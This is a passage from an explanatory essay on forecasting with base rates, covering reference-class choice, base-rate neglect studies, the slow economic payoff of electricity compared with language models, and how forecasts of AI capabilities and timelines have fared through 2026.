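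Freitas-Groff calls the work rough, and some of the arithmetic is clearly wrong. In the estimates of AI's share of the economy, for example, the weighted average is lower than the lowest figure that went into it. But fixing such mistakes probably wouldn't narrow the range much, which comes mostly from disagreement about what AI resembles.

### Choosing the class that suits

Critics call this sort of argument "reference-class tennis". Someone who expects a boom points to the 1960s, a sceptic points to the years since 2000, and each has a base rate that supports what they already thought. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has also complained that people use the outside view to end conversations by insisting that their class is the right one and that any objection is special pleading.

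Freitas-Groff thinks these objections have some force but don't make the exercise useless. Some reference classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of their frequencies suggests which estimates are reasonable. Comparing classes also shows what someone has to believe to reach an extreme answer. In the extinction exercise, people should worry more about AI the more closely they think its effect on humans will resemble humans' effect on other animals.

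Forecasters should find it harder to pick a convenient reference class if they name the class and give a reason for it before they count how often the event happened. This works less well when the history is well known. Most economists, for example, already know that growth was fast in the 1960s. In such cases the stated reason is more useful than the timing, since a forecaster who chooses the 1960s "because investment was high" should also have to include other periods of high investment.

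Forecasters can also use several classes and weight each by how closely it resembles the present. For the growth claim, suppose a forecaster uses the postwar boom, the 1990s and the years since 2000. None of the five separate five-year periods since 2000 passed 4%, so that frequency of zero needs the same correction as the inventions. The formula gives 0.5 ÷ 6, or about 8%. The table shows three possible sets of weights.

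| Main reason for the weights | Boom (42%) | 1990s (20%) | Since 2000 (8%) | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population growth is slow, but a new technology is spreading | 10% | 30% | 60% | 15% |
| AI will matter more than slow population growth | 30% | 40% | 30% | 23% |
| AI will take decades to pay off | 0% | 20% | 80% | 11% |

The weights are judgements, and there is no formula for measuring how similar the 2020s are to the 1990s. But three people with quite different views end up between 11% and 23%, a much narrower range than 0% to 42%, and each can see where the others disagree. All three could still be wrong if the economy has changed in a way that makes the old frequencies poor predictors.

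The normal curve fitted to economists' forecasts for 2025 to 2029 implies a similar probability, 16%, of growth above 4%. This is weak confirmation, because many of the economists said they had also relied on historical base rates.

After choosing a starting probability, a forecaster adjusts it for details of the current situation, such as the 4.3% growth rate in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% the quarter before. Brown also reports that a measure of private demand rose at a 5.8% rate in the third quarter. If a forecaster thinks a quarter that strong is one and a half times as likely at the start of a five-year boom as at other times, Bayes' rule raises a starting probability of 15% to about 21%.

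## The causes behind a base rate

A base rate is how often something happened under particular conditions. If those conditions change, an accurate base rate can still be a poor guide to the next case. So a forecaster who has chosen a reference class also needs to ask why its events happened as often as they did.

### The cab problem

Psychologists have long used this puzzle to study how people handle base rates. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In that city, 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and a court finds that in similar light the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

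If cabs of each colour have accidents in proportion to their numbers, 1,000 such accidents would involve a Blue cab 150 times and a Green cab 850 times. The witness would correctly say "Blue" in 120 of the Blue cases and wrongly say "Blue" in 170 of the Green ones. Of the 290 times the witness says "Blue", 120 are correct, or 41%. So even after hearing the witness say "Blue", we should think the cab was probably Green.

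Few people answer this way. In *Causal Schemata in Judgments Under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1977) report giving versions of the puzzle to several hundred people. The most common answer was 80%, which matches the witness's accuracy but ignores the base rate.

Tversky and Kahneman then changed one sentence. In the new version, the two companies are the same size, but Green cabs are involved in 85% of the city's accidents. The calculation is the same, and the correct answer is still 41%. Only 18% of the 72 people who saw this version answered 80%, compared with 45% of the 69 who saw the original, and the median answer fell to 55%. They explain the difference by arguing that the accident figures suggest a cause. If Green's drivers are reckless, any Green cab is more likely to crash, whereas a large number of Green cabs doesn't make any one of them more dangerous.

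Treating the two figures differently makes some sense. The 15% share of cabs is a fair starting point only if Blue and Green cabs crash equally often. If each Blue cab were three times as likely to crash as each Green cab, the odds of Blue before the witness's testimony would be 45 to 85 instead of 15 to 85, and the probability of Blue after it would be 68%.

A base rate is evidence about a new case only to the extent that the causes that produced it still operate. Suppose Green's drivers really were reckless, but the company had replaced them before last night's accident with drivers as careful as Blue's. The companies are the same size, so the odds before hearing the witness are now even, and the right answer is 80%. The old accident figures are still correct, but they are no longer evidence about last night's accident.

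### Whether a visible cause helps

Other experiments suggest that people pay more attention to a base rate when they can see a cause behind it. Tversky and Kahneman describe one in which the psychologist Icek Ajzen asked people how likely a particular student was to have passed an exam. Some people learned that 75% of the class had passed, which suggests an easy exam, and others that 75% had failed. The two groups' average estimates differed by 34 percentage points. The difference was only 12 points when people learned instead that a researcher had deliberately picked a sample in which 75% had passed or failed.

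Krynski took the idea further in a 2006 doctoral thesis at MIT, *The Role of Temporal Factors and Prior Knowledge in Causal Learning*, and published the research the following year with Joshua Tenenbaum, who supervised it. They argued that people reason well about probabilities when they can fit every figure into their mental picture of what causes what. In a standard problem about breast cancer, for example, 2% of the women at a screening have cancer and most of those test positive, but so do 6% of the women without cancer. The chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer is about 25%, but many people guess far higher. Krynski suspected that the 6% confused them because the problem gave no cause for it. In a new version, 6% of the women without cancer have a harmless cyst that looks like a tumour on the X-ray.

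Krynski changed the cab problem in a similar way. The witness now sees colours accurately, but faded paint makes 20% of each company's cabs look like the other company's. The table shows how many people gave the correct answer to each version.

| Problem | Correct answer | Usual wording | With a visible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, simple figures | 25% | 16 of 76 (21%) | 31 of 79 (39%) |
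| Breast cancer, fuller figures | 5% | 4 of 29 (14%) | 11 of 30 (37%) |
| Cab | 41% | 2 of 23 (9%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The new wording in these problems gives a cause for the misleading evidence, not for the base rate. People were much more likely to use the base rate with this wording, even though the share of Blue cabs was still 15% and was no better explained than before.

Later studies found weaker effects or none. Sloman (2003), in *Causal Models can be Used to Predict Base-Rate Neglect*, had already given Tversky and Kahneman's two versions of the cab problem to 337 people online, and the median answer was 75% for both. Sloman also asked which facts affected their judgement, and people who considered both the base rate and the witness relevant gave lower answers than those who considered only the witness relevant. People's ideas about what was relevant affected their answers, but changing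 one sentence of the problem wasn't enough to change those ideas.

McNair and Feeney (2014), in *When does information about causal structure improve statistical reasoning?*, tried to repeat the breast cancer result with Krynski and Tenenbaum's own wording and found no clear difference. On other problems, a visible cause sometimes helped but never raised the share of correct answers above about 25%. In *Whose statistical reasoning is facilitated by a causal structure intervention?* (McNair and Feeney, 2015), a visible cause helped in one experiment (13 of 71 people were right with one, 5 of 73 without) but made no clear difference overall in another (17% with, 11% without). In both experiments, it helped only people who were good with numbers. Hayes, Ngo and colleagues (2018), in *Causal explanation improves judgment under uncertainty, but rarely in a Bayesian way*, found no increase in correct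 answers in two of three experiments.

Most of Krynski's participants were MIT students, so skill with numbers may explain part of the gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because half the people in the first breast cancer experiment were airport passengers, whose answers didn't differ significantly from the students'.

Konuk, Navarre and Mascarenhas (2024), in *Effects of causal structure and evidential impact on probabilistic reasoning*, point out another difficulty. Naming a cause also changes the evidential impact of a test result, which is how far the result raises the probability of an explanation. A positive result makes a cyst much more likely, but it doesn't make "no cancer" more likely. Someone who judged explanations by evidential impact would therefore take the cyst more seriously even without thinking about causes.

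To separate the two effects, Konuk and colleagues made up a story about a village that picks 100 men for a parade and then makes 50 of them leaders. In every version, 30 of the 50 leaders are young, so the chance that a given leader is young is 60%. The young men start either as a minority of 40 who do well in the contest to become leaders, or as a majority of 70 who do badly. The researchers also varied whether age mattered at each stage. For example, a priestess might favour young men for the parade, or a blindfolded child might draw the names.

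The 352 participants gave the young men a higher chance if the men had done well in the contest, although the correct answer was always 60%. They gave too much weight to the contest and too little to the base rate. Making age a cause of who joined the parade had no clear effect on accuracy, and making it a cause of who won the contest made the answers less accurate. People notice causes but don't always give them the right weight.

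### Adjusting a rate by its causes

Forecasters can do better by working through the causes deliberately:

1. List what produced the past rate, including how somebody chose the cases.
2. Ask which of these causes apply to the new case.
3. Raise or lower the rate for causes that have changed, and for any new ones.
4. Move only part of the way to the adjusted figure, because the list of causes is probably incomplete.

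Another of Krynski's experiments shows why the causes matter even when the rates are identical. In a college poetry class, 70% of the students are 5'7" or shorter because most of the students are women. On the college's mixed horse-racing team, 70% of the members are also 5'7" or shorter, but because the team recruits short people. A man in the poetry class is as likely to be tall as any other male student, since the class is short only because it has so many women. A man on the racing team is probably short, because the team chose him in the same way as everyone else. The participants' answers largely followed this distinction.

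Similarly, part of US economic growth in the 1960s came from faster population growth, and that part shouldn't raise a forecast for 2030.

Vaccines show how far a forecaster may need to adjust a base rate when its causes change. Before 2020, the fastest development of a new vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. Much of the usual development time was spent waiting. Companies finished one stage of testing before paying for the next, trials had to continue until enough volunteers had caught the disease, and factories started production only after approval. In 2020 governments paid companies to overlap the stages and start manufacturing early, and Covid-19 was so common that trials produced results within months. British and American regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

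A forecaster who relied on the four-year record would have been badly wrong. One who considered only money and trial times might have felt certain of success, which would also have been a mistake, because some vaccines fail for biological reasons that money has not overcome. Researchers have been looking for an HIV vaccine since the 1980s, for example.

The last step in the list guards against this kind of mistake. A simple way to carry it out is

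forecast = *w* × adjusted rate + (1 − *w*) × raw rate

where *w* is the chance that the list includes the causes that matter most. The formula of Ord and colleagues for arguments that may be flawed has the same form. If the list is wrong, the forecaster falls back on the raw rate, which includes the effects of causes that nobody has identified.

The best reason for a high *w* is that the causes explain why the past cases differed. For example, if old factory buildings delayed the use of electric motors, industries with new buildings should have adopted motors sooner.

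### Why electric motors took forty years

The economic historian Paul David thought that economists could learn about computers from the history of electricity. New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But according to a History News Network commentary on David's work, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making businesses more efficient. Electric lighting and motors reached 50% on David's measures of adoption only in the 1920s, when they began to affect productivity growth.

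The main obstacle was the factories themselves. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned every machine through shafts and belts. Owners stacked the machines on several floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. At first many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. This saved some energy but left the work much as it was.

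The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) dates the whole change to between 1880 and 1930 and concludes that saving energy mattered less than getting more output from the same labour and capital. Without the shafts, owners could put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines to suit the flow of work.

But an owner needed a new building to do this, and the old one usually still worked. *The Dynamo, the Computer and ChatGPT* quotes David, who blames the slow pace on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". The differences between industries support this explanation. The best electric factories appeared first in industries that were growing fast and putting up new buildings anyway, such as tobacco and transport equipment. In other industries, they appeared as the old buildings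 wore out.

This is good evidence that old buildings caused much of the delay. It also means the forty years depended on how long factories of that period lasted, so there is no reason to expect other technologies to follow the same timetable. David (1989), in *Computer And Dynamo*, advised economists to think in long periods but also stressed that such transitions depend on the circumstances in which they happen.

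In 2010 the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn published a broader base rate, estimated from 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones. That average includes many poor countries that had to import machinery or build railways and power lines. Language models reached people in most of the world within months, because they run in distant data centres and users need only an internet connection. The 45-year lag is therefore a poor guide to how soon language models will arrive in a country, and it cannot be used to predict how long a country will take to use them well.

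### Whether the same causes slow language models

The need for **new equipment** slowed the adoption of electricity the most, but it should slow language models much less, because an office that wants to use one usually has the computers already. AI companies still have to build data centres, which takes time and a great deal of electricity, but a law firm doesn't have to wait for its building to wear out, as factories did. Old software is the closest equivalent to an old factory, since a bank with records in several incompatible systems may have to connect or replace those systems before an AI model can do much with the records.

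**Reorganised work** is probably the most important cause that still applies. In the survey Nordqvist describes, about 45% of workers used generative AI, but it took up only 6.3% of all working hours. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, the average user spends about 14% of their working time with it. Many are presumably adding a chatbot to an otherwise unchanged job, much as factory owners attached a motor to the old shafts.

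Firms have been slower than individuals to adopt AI. In mid-2025 only about 9% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they had recently used it to produce goods or services. The question was narrow and most firms are small, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the survey of workers. Still, an employee can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, while a firm that wants to reorganise around AI has to decide who checks the output, who is responsible for mistakes and what staff will do with the time saved.

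**Scarce skills** should delay AI less than they delayed electrification. At first, few engineers and architects knew how to design electric factories. People can give a language model instructions in ordinary English and ask it for help when they get stuck. But someone still has to recognise wrong answers, and a beginner may not be able to. Redesigning a department around AI takes a different skill, which few managers have had time to learn.

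**Regulation** delays some uses of AI much more than others. Nobody needs a permit to draft an email or a marketing plan with AI. Medicine, banking and aviation have rules about who may make a decision, and firms in those industries may be liable for an AI model's errors. The delay for the whole economy depends on how much of its output comes from such industries.

Some causes are new with AI. A language model can produce a wrong answer that looks right, so firms have to spend time checking, whereas a motor that failed simply stopped. Two other differences could speed up adoption. A developer can improve a model for all its users at once, but a factory that wanted a better motor had to buy one. AI models can also do some of the reorganising, for example by rewriting old software that obstructs it.

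How much time is saved by removing one cause of delay depends on whether it overlaps with the others. Suppose replacing equipment takes 30 years and reorganising work takes 25. If firms do both at once, the change takes 30 years, and removing the first delay saves only five. If they have to replace the equipment before they can reorganise, the change takes 55 years, and removing the first delay saves 30. Electricity was closer to the second case, since factory owners often couldn't rearrange their machines until they had a new building. That is a reason to expect language models to affect the economy sooner than electricity did, but we still don't know how long reorganising offices will take.

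### A worked adjustment

For example, the method can estimate how likely a general-purpose technology is to clearly raise national productivity growth within ten years of its first commercial use. Steam engines, electric power and computers all took longer, so there are no successes in three cases. With the statistical correction that Freitas-Groff used for threatening inventions, the estimate is 0.5 ÷ 4, or about 13%.

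Economists call something a general-purpose technology only after it has spread across the economy, so this reference class leaves out promising inventions that never spread. The 13% therefore applies only if language models turn out to be a general-purpose technology, and we can't use it to estimate how likely that is.

Suppose a forecaster goes through the causes of delay and decides that 35% is a more reasonable figure for language models, mainly because users don't need new buildings. This is a judgement, and another forecaster might say 20% or 50%. If *w*, the chance that the list includes the causes that matter most, is 50%, the forecast is halfway between 35% and 13%, or about 24%. It would be 18% if *w* were 25%, and 29% if *w* were 75%.

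With only three past cases, the raw rate is weak evidence. But the causal argument is also weak, because it relies on one well-studied example, electricity, and on guesses about how firms will behave.

### When this time is different

People discard good base rates too easily when a particular case strongly impresses them. Those impressed by a new technology often say that history doesn't apply to it. They may be right, as they were about Covid-19 vaccines.

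Tversky and Kahneman describe an example from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Eugene Borgida. In an earlier experiment, 15 people had each heard a man in another room apparently having a seizure and begging for help. None of them went to him at his first request, and six never left their booths. Nisbett and Borgida told some people these results, then showed them short films of interviews supposedly with three of the participants, who seemed friendly and normal. People who knew the results were as likely to predict that these men had helped as people who had not been told. An impressive demonstration of an AI model could similarly lead people to ignore how long electricity took, even if they know it.

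As economic growth sped up in the late 1990s, some commentators announced a "new economy" in which computers and the internet had removed the old limits on growth. They had identified a real cause, since computing did raise productivity, but they were wrong to expect the fast growth to last.

Before setting a base rate aside, a forecaster should be able to show that a particular cause produced the old rate, that this cause is now absent or much weaker, and that no other cause is likely to produce the same result. In the comparison between electricity and language models, the first two points are fairly well supported, because old buildings delayed the adoption of electric motors but don't delay chatbots. The third is poorly supported, because reorganising work could cause a long delay by itself.

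Fast adoption alone is only weak evidence against this objection. In 1987, when computers were already common in offices, the economist Robert Solow remarked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. If technologies can spread widely for years before they raise productivity, wide use is only slightly more likely if the economic effects will come soon than if they will come late, so its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1.

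Better evidence would come from firms where the remaining cause of delay, the need to reorganise, is weakest. New firms have no old procedures to change, so if this need is delaying AI's effects, firms founded since 2023 should produce more per worker than similar older firms in the same industry, and the gap should be larger than it was between new and old firms in the past. It would also help to know whether established firms that have reorganised are becoming more productive than those that haven't, and whether AI's share of working hours is rising faster than the number of users.

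Suppose a forecaster starts with a 24% probability that language models will raise national productivity growth within the ten years. The forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of seeing such a gap between new and old firms by 2028 if they will, and a 20% chance if they won't. Finding the gap would raise the forecast to just under 50%, while finding no gap would lower it to about 14%, almost back to the raw base rate.

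## How forecasts of AI capabilities have fared

Forecasts of what AI models can do are easier to check than forecasts of their economic effects, because researchers can test a new model within days of its release. By late 2026, enough of these forecasts had reached their target dates to show that most forecasters had expected too little progress, although a few who corrected for this expected too much.

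### The 2022 tournament

The largest early test came from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which also produced the conflicting estimates of extinction risk. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast the answers to 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened.

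Three of the AI questions were about scores on well-known tests. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. Another question was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

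| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column gives the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour for each result. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios to get about 65 to 1. Someone with no earlier reason to prefer either group would then be 98% sure that the experts' forecasts were better.

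But the results were not independent, because more computing power and better training methods raised scores on all four tests. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities therefore gives too low a chance of all four results. The product is about one in 32,000, and few of the superforecasters would have offered a bet at those odds.

If the general speed of AI progress instead decided all four results, and any speed high enough for Olympiad gold would also have produced the other three, then the chance of all four is the chance of the gold medal, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The ratio falls from 65 to 3.7, and the person with no earlier preference should be only 79% sure that the experts did better. The right ratio is probably between 3.7 and 65, and closer to 3.7 the more the results depended on the same advances.

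The experts also did badly. If we again treat the results as independent, the likelihood ratio would favor a forecaster who had given each one a 60% chance over the experts by another 65 to 1.

By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million.

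The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in AI, hydrogen and carbon capture. This made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about the other two, so their lead on the AI questions may partly reflect specialists' optimism about their own fields. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters easily beat a sample of the educated public, but they did not beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works well for most questions about nuclear weapons but poorly for AI test scores.

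Taking the median of the participants' forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. A median cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but it can't correct an error that most people share, such as expecting AI progress to be slow.

The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term dangers to trust. But it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions that had resolved and their estimates of the risks by 2100.

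A question due in 2030 may separate the groups more clearly. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

### Measuring AI by the length of a task

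A test with a fixed set of questions stops being useful once models get nearly all of them right. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that leading AI tests often reach this point within two years of release. (Language models drafted most of that text, and researchers at the RAND Corporation checked it.)

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the evaluator METR, proposed a measure that can keep rising as models improve. METR timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's 50% time horizon, which Cotra tried to forecast, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time skilled people take, however long the model takes.

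Time horizons have grown exponentially, but the growth rate has changed. The first three rows of the table come from Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and the last comes from Kinniment and colleagues.

| Period | Time to double | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | about 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9 times |
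| January to August 2025 | about 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Estimate of November 2026 | about 110 days | 10 times |

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. A forecaster who assumed the long-run average growth rate would have predicted about seven and a half hours by November 2026. That forecast would have been right that the horizon would grow, but Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours, more than three times the predicted figure.

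Expecting the trend to speed up was also risky. In early 2025, Greenblatt saw reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August. They fell well short, though progress was about 50% faster than the long-run average.

Cotra may have overcorrected in the same way. Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours allowed for slightly faster progress than the long-run trend, which pointed to just under 20 hours. In March Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours, but in November METR reported 27 hours, much closer to the original forecast. The comparison is imperfect because METR had switched to harder tasks, on which the same model would probably have a shorter horizon.

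METR had to make that switch because it was running out of difficult tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that the newest models could already do most of the tasks in an expanded set.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too high or too low. An error of up to that size in the 27-hour figure would put the true horizon between about 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time would stay the same, because the error would multiply every horizon by the same number.

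That check could not rule out the possibility that METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. If it did, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary professional, and the doubling time itself could be wrong.

Cotra also doubts that the measure will keep its meaning. Several people can't usefully split the work of fixing one small bug, but a manager can break a month-long project into shorter pieces. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any length. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a large project well is itself long and difficult work.

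### The expert panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people every month. Its 339 experts include leading computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

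In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the best AI score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the 2030 forecast with a score of 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

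The jump was less dramatic than it sounds. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. The previous leaders had solved one each, three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the number of problems that at least one model could solve from three to five. Even so, the experts had expected that score to take five years.

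The panel was also too cautious about time horizons. In April and May 2026 the institute asked it to forecast a stricter version of METR's measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, close to the long-run average but slower than the recent rate. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

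Respondents to the same survey also forecast when a model would reach a time horizon of eight hours at 80% reliability. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. From 3.1 hours in May 2026, the horizon would reach eight hours by about February 2027 even if it grew only at its long-run average rate. The experts' date makes sense only if they expected a sharp slowdown or thought that METR would be unable to measure such long horizons.

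Panel members revised their views upwards slightly. The institute twice asked 264 of the experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had expected less from AI in 2025, raised their average more.

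A headline such as "experts expect 33% by 2030" gives only the median of forecasts that differed widely. Murphy and colleagues calculated that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The clearest surprise came in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems as the most important open questions, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* says the panel was asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

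On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It met even the earliest of the panel's deadlines.

A quarter of the experts had given at least a 50% chance of this happening by 2030, and another quarter had given 10% or less. The proof favours any forecast in the first group over any in the second by at least 5 to 1, though one event can't refute a forecast of 20%.

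The history of the problems may explain why 20% seemed reasonable. One was solved in 25 years, which implies a chance of about 4% a year, or 18% over five years, that anybody would solve one. The experts' estimate of the chance that AI would help solve one by 2030 was about the same. But no AI could help during those 25 years, so the record was a poor guide once that changed.

Mathematicians could confirm the result quickly because Alpöge wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after checking that the code compiled, that it proved the right statement and that several independent programs accepted it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate check that found no errors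 in the proof's 175,187 files.

The wording of the question mattered a great deal. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. That easily counts as substantial assistance, but it would not satisfy Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which requires the AI to work independently and the proof to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. The 17 people who had answered that question gave a median date of December 2035.

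A forecast that AI would soon *explain* the Riemann hypothesis would also still be unresolved. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's guide to the proof for human readers was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 statements it did not prove.

### What makes a capability forecast more likely

A measured trend helps most when the forecast leaves room for the trend to slow. If time horizons grew tenfold again, the horizon of the best public models would rise from 27 hours in November 2026 to about 270 a year later. At the long-run average growth rate, it would reach about 90. A forecast of more than 50 hours would come true even if horizons only doubled, while a forecast of more than 250 would come true only if the fastest growth so far continued.

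AI progress may slow down. Part of its recent speed probably comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Companies have been devoting a growing share of their computing power to it, and that share can't grow forever.

AI progress is more likely, and easier to verify, on tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can mark the answers, as it can in mathematics and much of programming. Some of METR's newer tasks need judgement, and models do worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

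Ordinary office work often needs judgement of this kind. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that led its index of AI capabilities. Forecasts that models will score better in mathematics next year should therefore be held with more confidence than forecasts that a model will choose good research projects. This gap may not last, since Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

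When a trend has a **known cause**, a forecaster can check the cause as well as the trend. For AI, the best understood cause is computing power. Companies plan data centres years ahead, so a forecaster can see part of next year's supply already under construction. The median expert on the institute's panel expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. If construction stalled, a forecaster would have reason to lower a forecast of AI capabilities before any test score changed. Sarma and colleagues regard trends in computing power as one of the few inputs to AI forecasts with predictive value. These trends are much less useful for predicting which particular skills will improve.

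A forecaster's record on similar questions is a better guide to their accuracy than a good general record. Most superforecasters earned the title by predicting political events, and in 2022 they gave lower probabilities than the experts to all four AI results. Records specific to AI are still short. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and many of the resolved forecasts concern tests that models have since mastered. Success at predicting test scores is also weak evidence that a forecaster can predict discoveries.

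### Patel and Erdil

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics.

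Two weeks later the researcher Ege Erdil gave more cautious figures in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil put about a 20% chance on an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, leading to AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

These forecasts are not exact opposites. Patel gives dates without probabilities, although "expects" presumably means more than 50%. Erdil's 20% has an earlier deadline than Patel's 2030 and covers only one way of reaching the outcome. Full automation may also require more than matching the best experts, since employers would have to use the AI. Such differences in wording can shift forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116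 for the full automation of labour.

Wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Dividing the forecast into two steps helps explain the rest. First, AI has to become as good as the best people at AI research. Then this has to speed up progress enough to produce AI that matches experts in every other field. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) makes the same division when discussing a METR study of Anthropic. The study suggested that AI might already be doubling the company's rate of progress. Davidson took this as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an explosion in AI progress afterwards.

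Davidson's main doubt is about computing power. AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and a company that suddenly had a million more researchers would have no more chips than before. A doubling of speed without a serious shortage of computing power rules out the view that such limits apply immediately, but they could still apply later.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people both give an 80% chance to AI matching the best AI researchers by the end of 2028. One thinks that if it does, there is a 75% chance that this leads to AI matching experts in every field by the end of 2030, and the other thinks 25%. Their overall forecasts are 60% and 20%, although they agree on the chance that AI will match the best AI researchers.

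Patel's reliance on mathematics is probably another source of disagreement with Erdil. Advances in mathematics are strong evidence about other subjects with checkable answers, such as programming, but weaker evidence about work that depends on judgement. The more someone expects skill in mathematics to carry over to such work, the closer they should be to Patel's view than to Erdil's.

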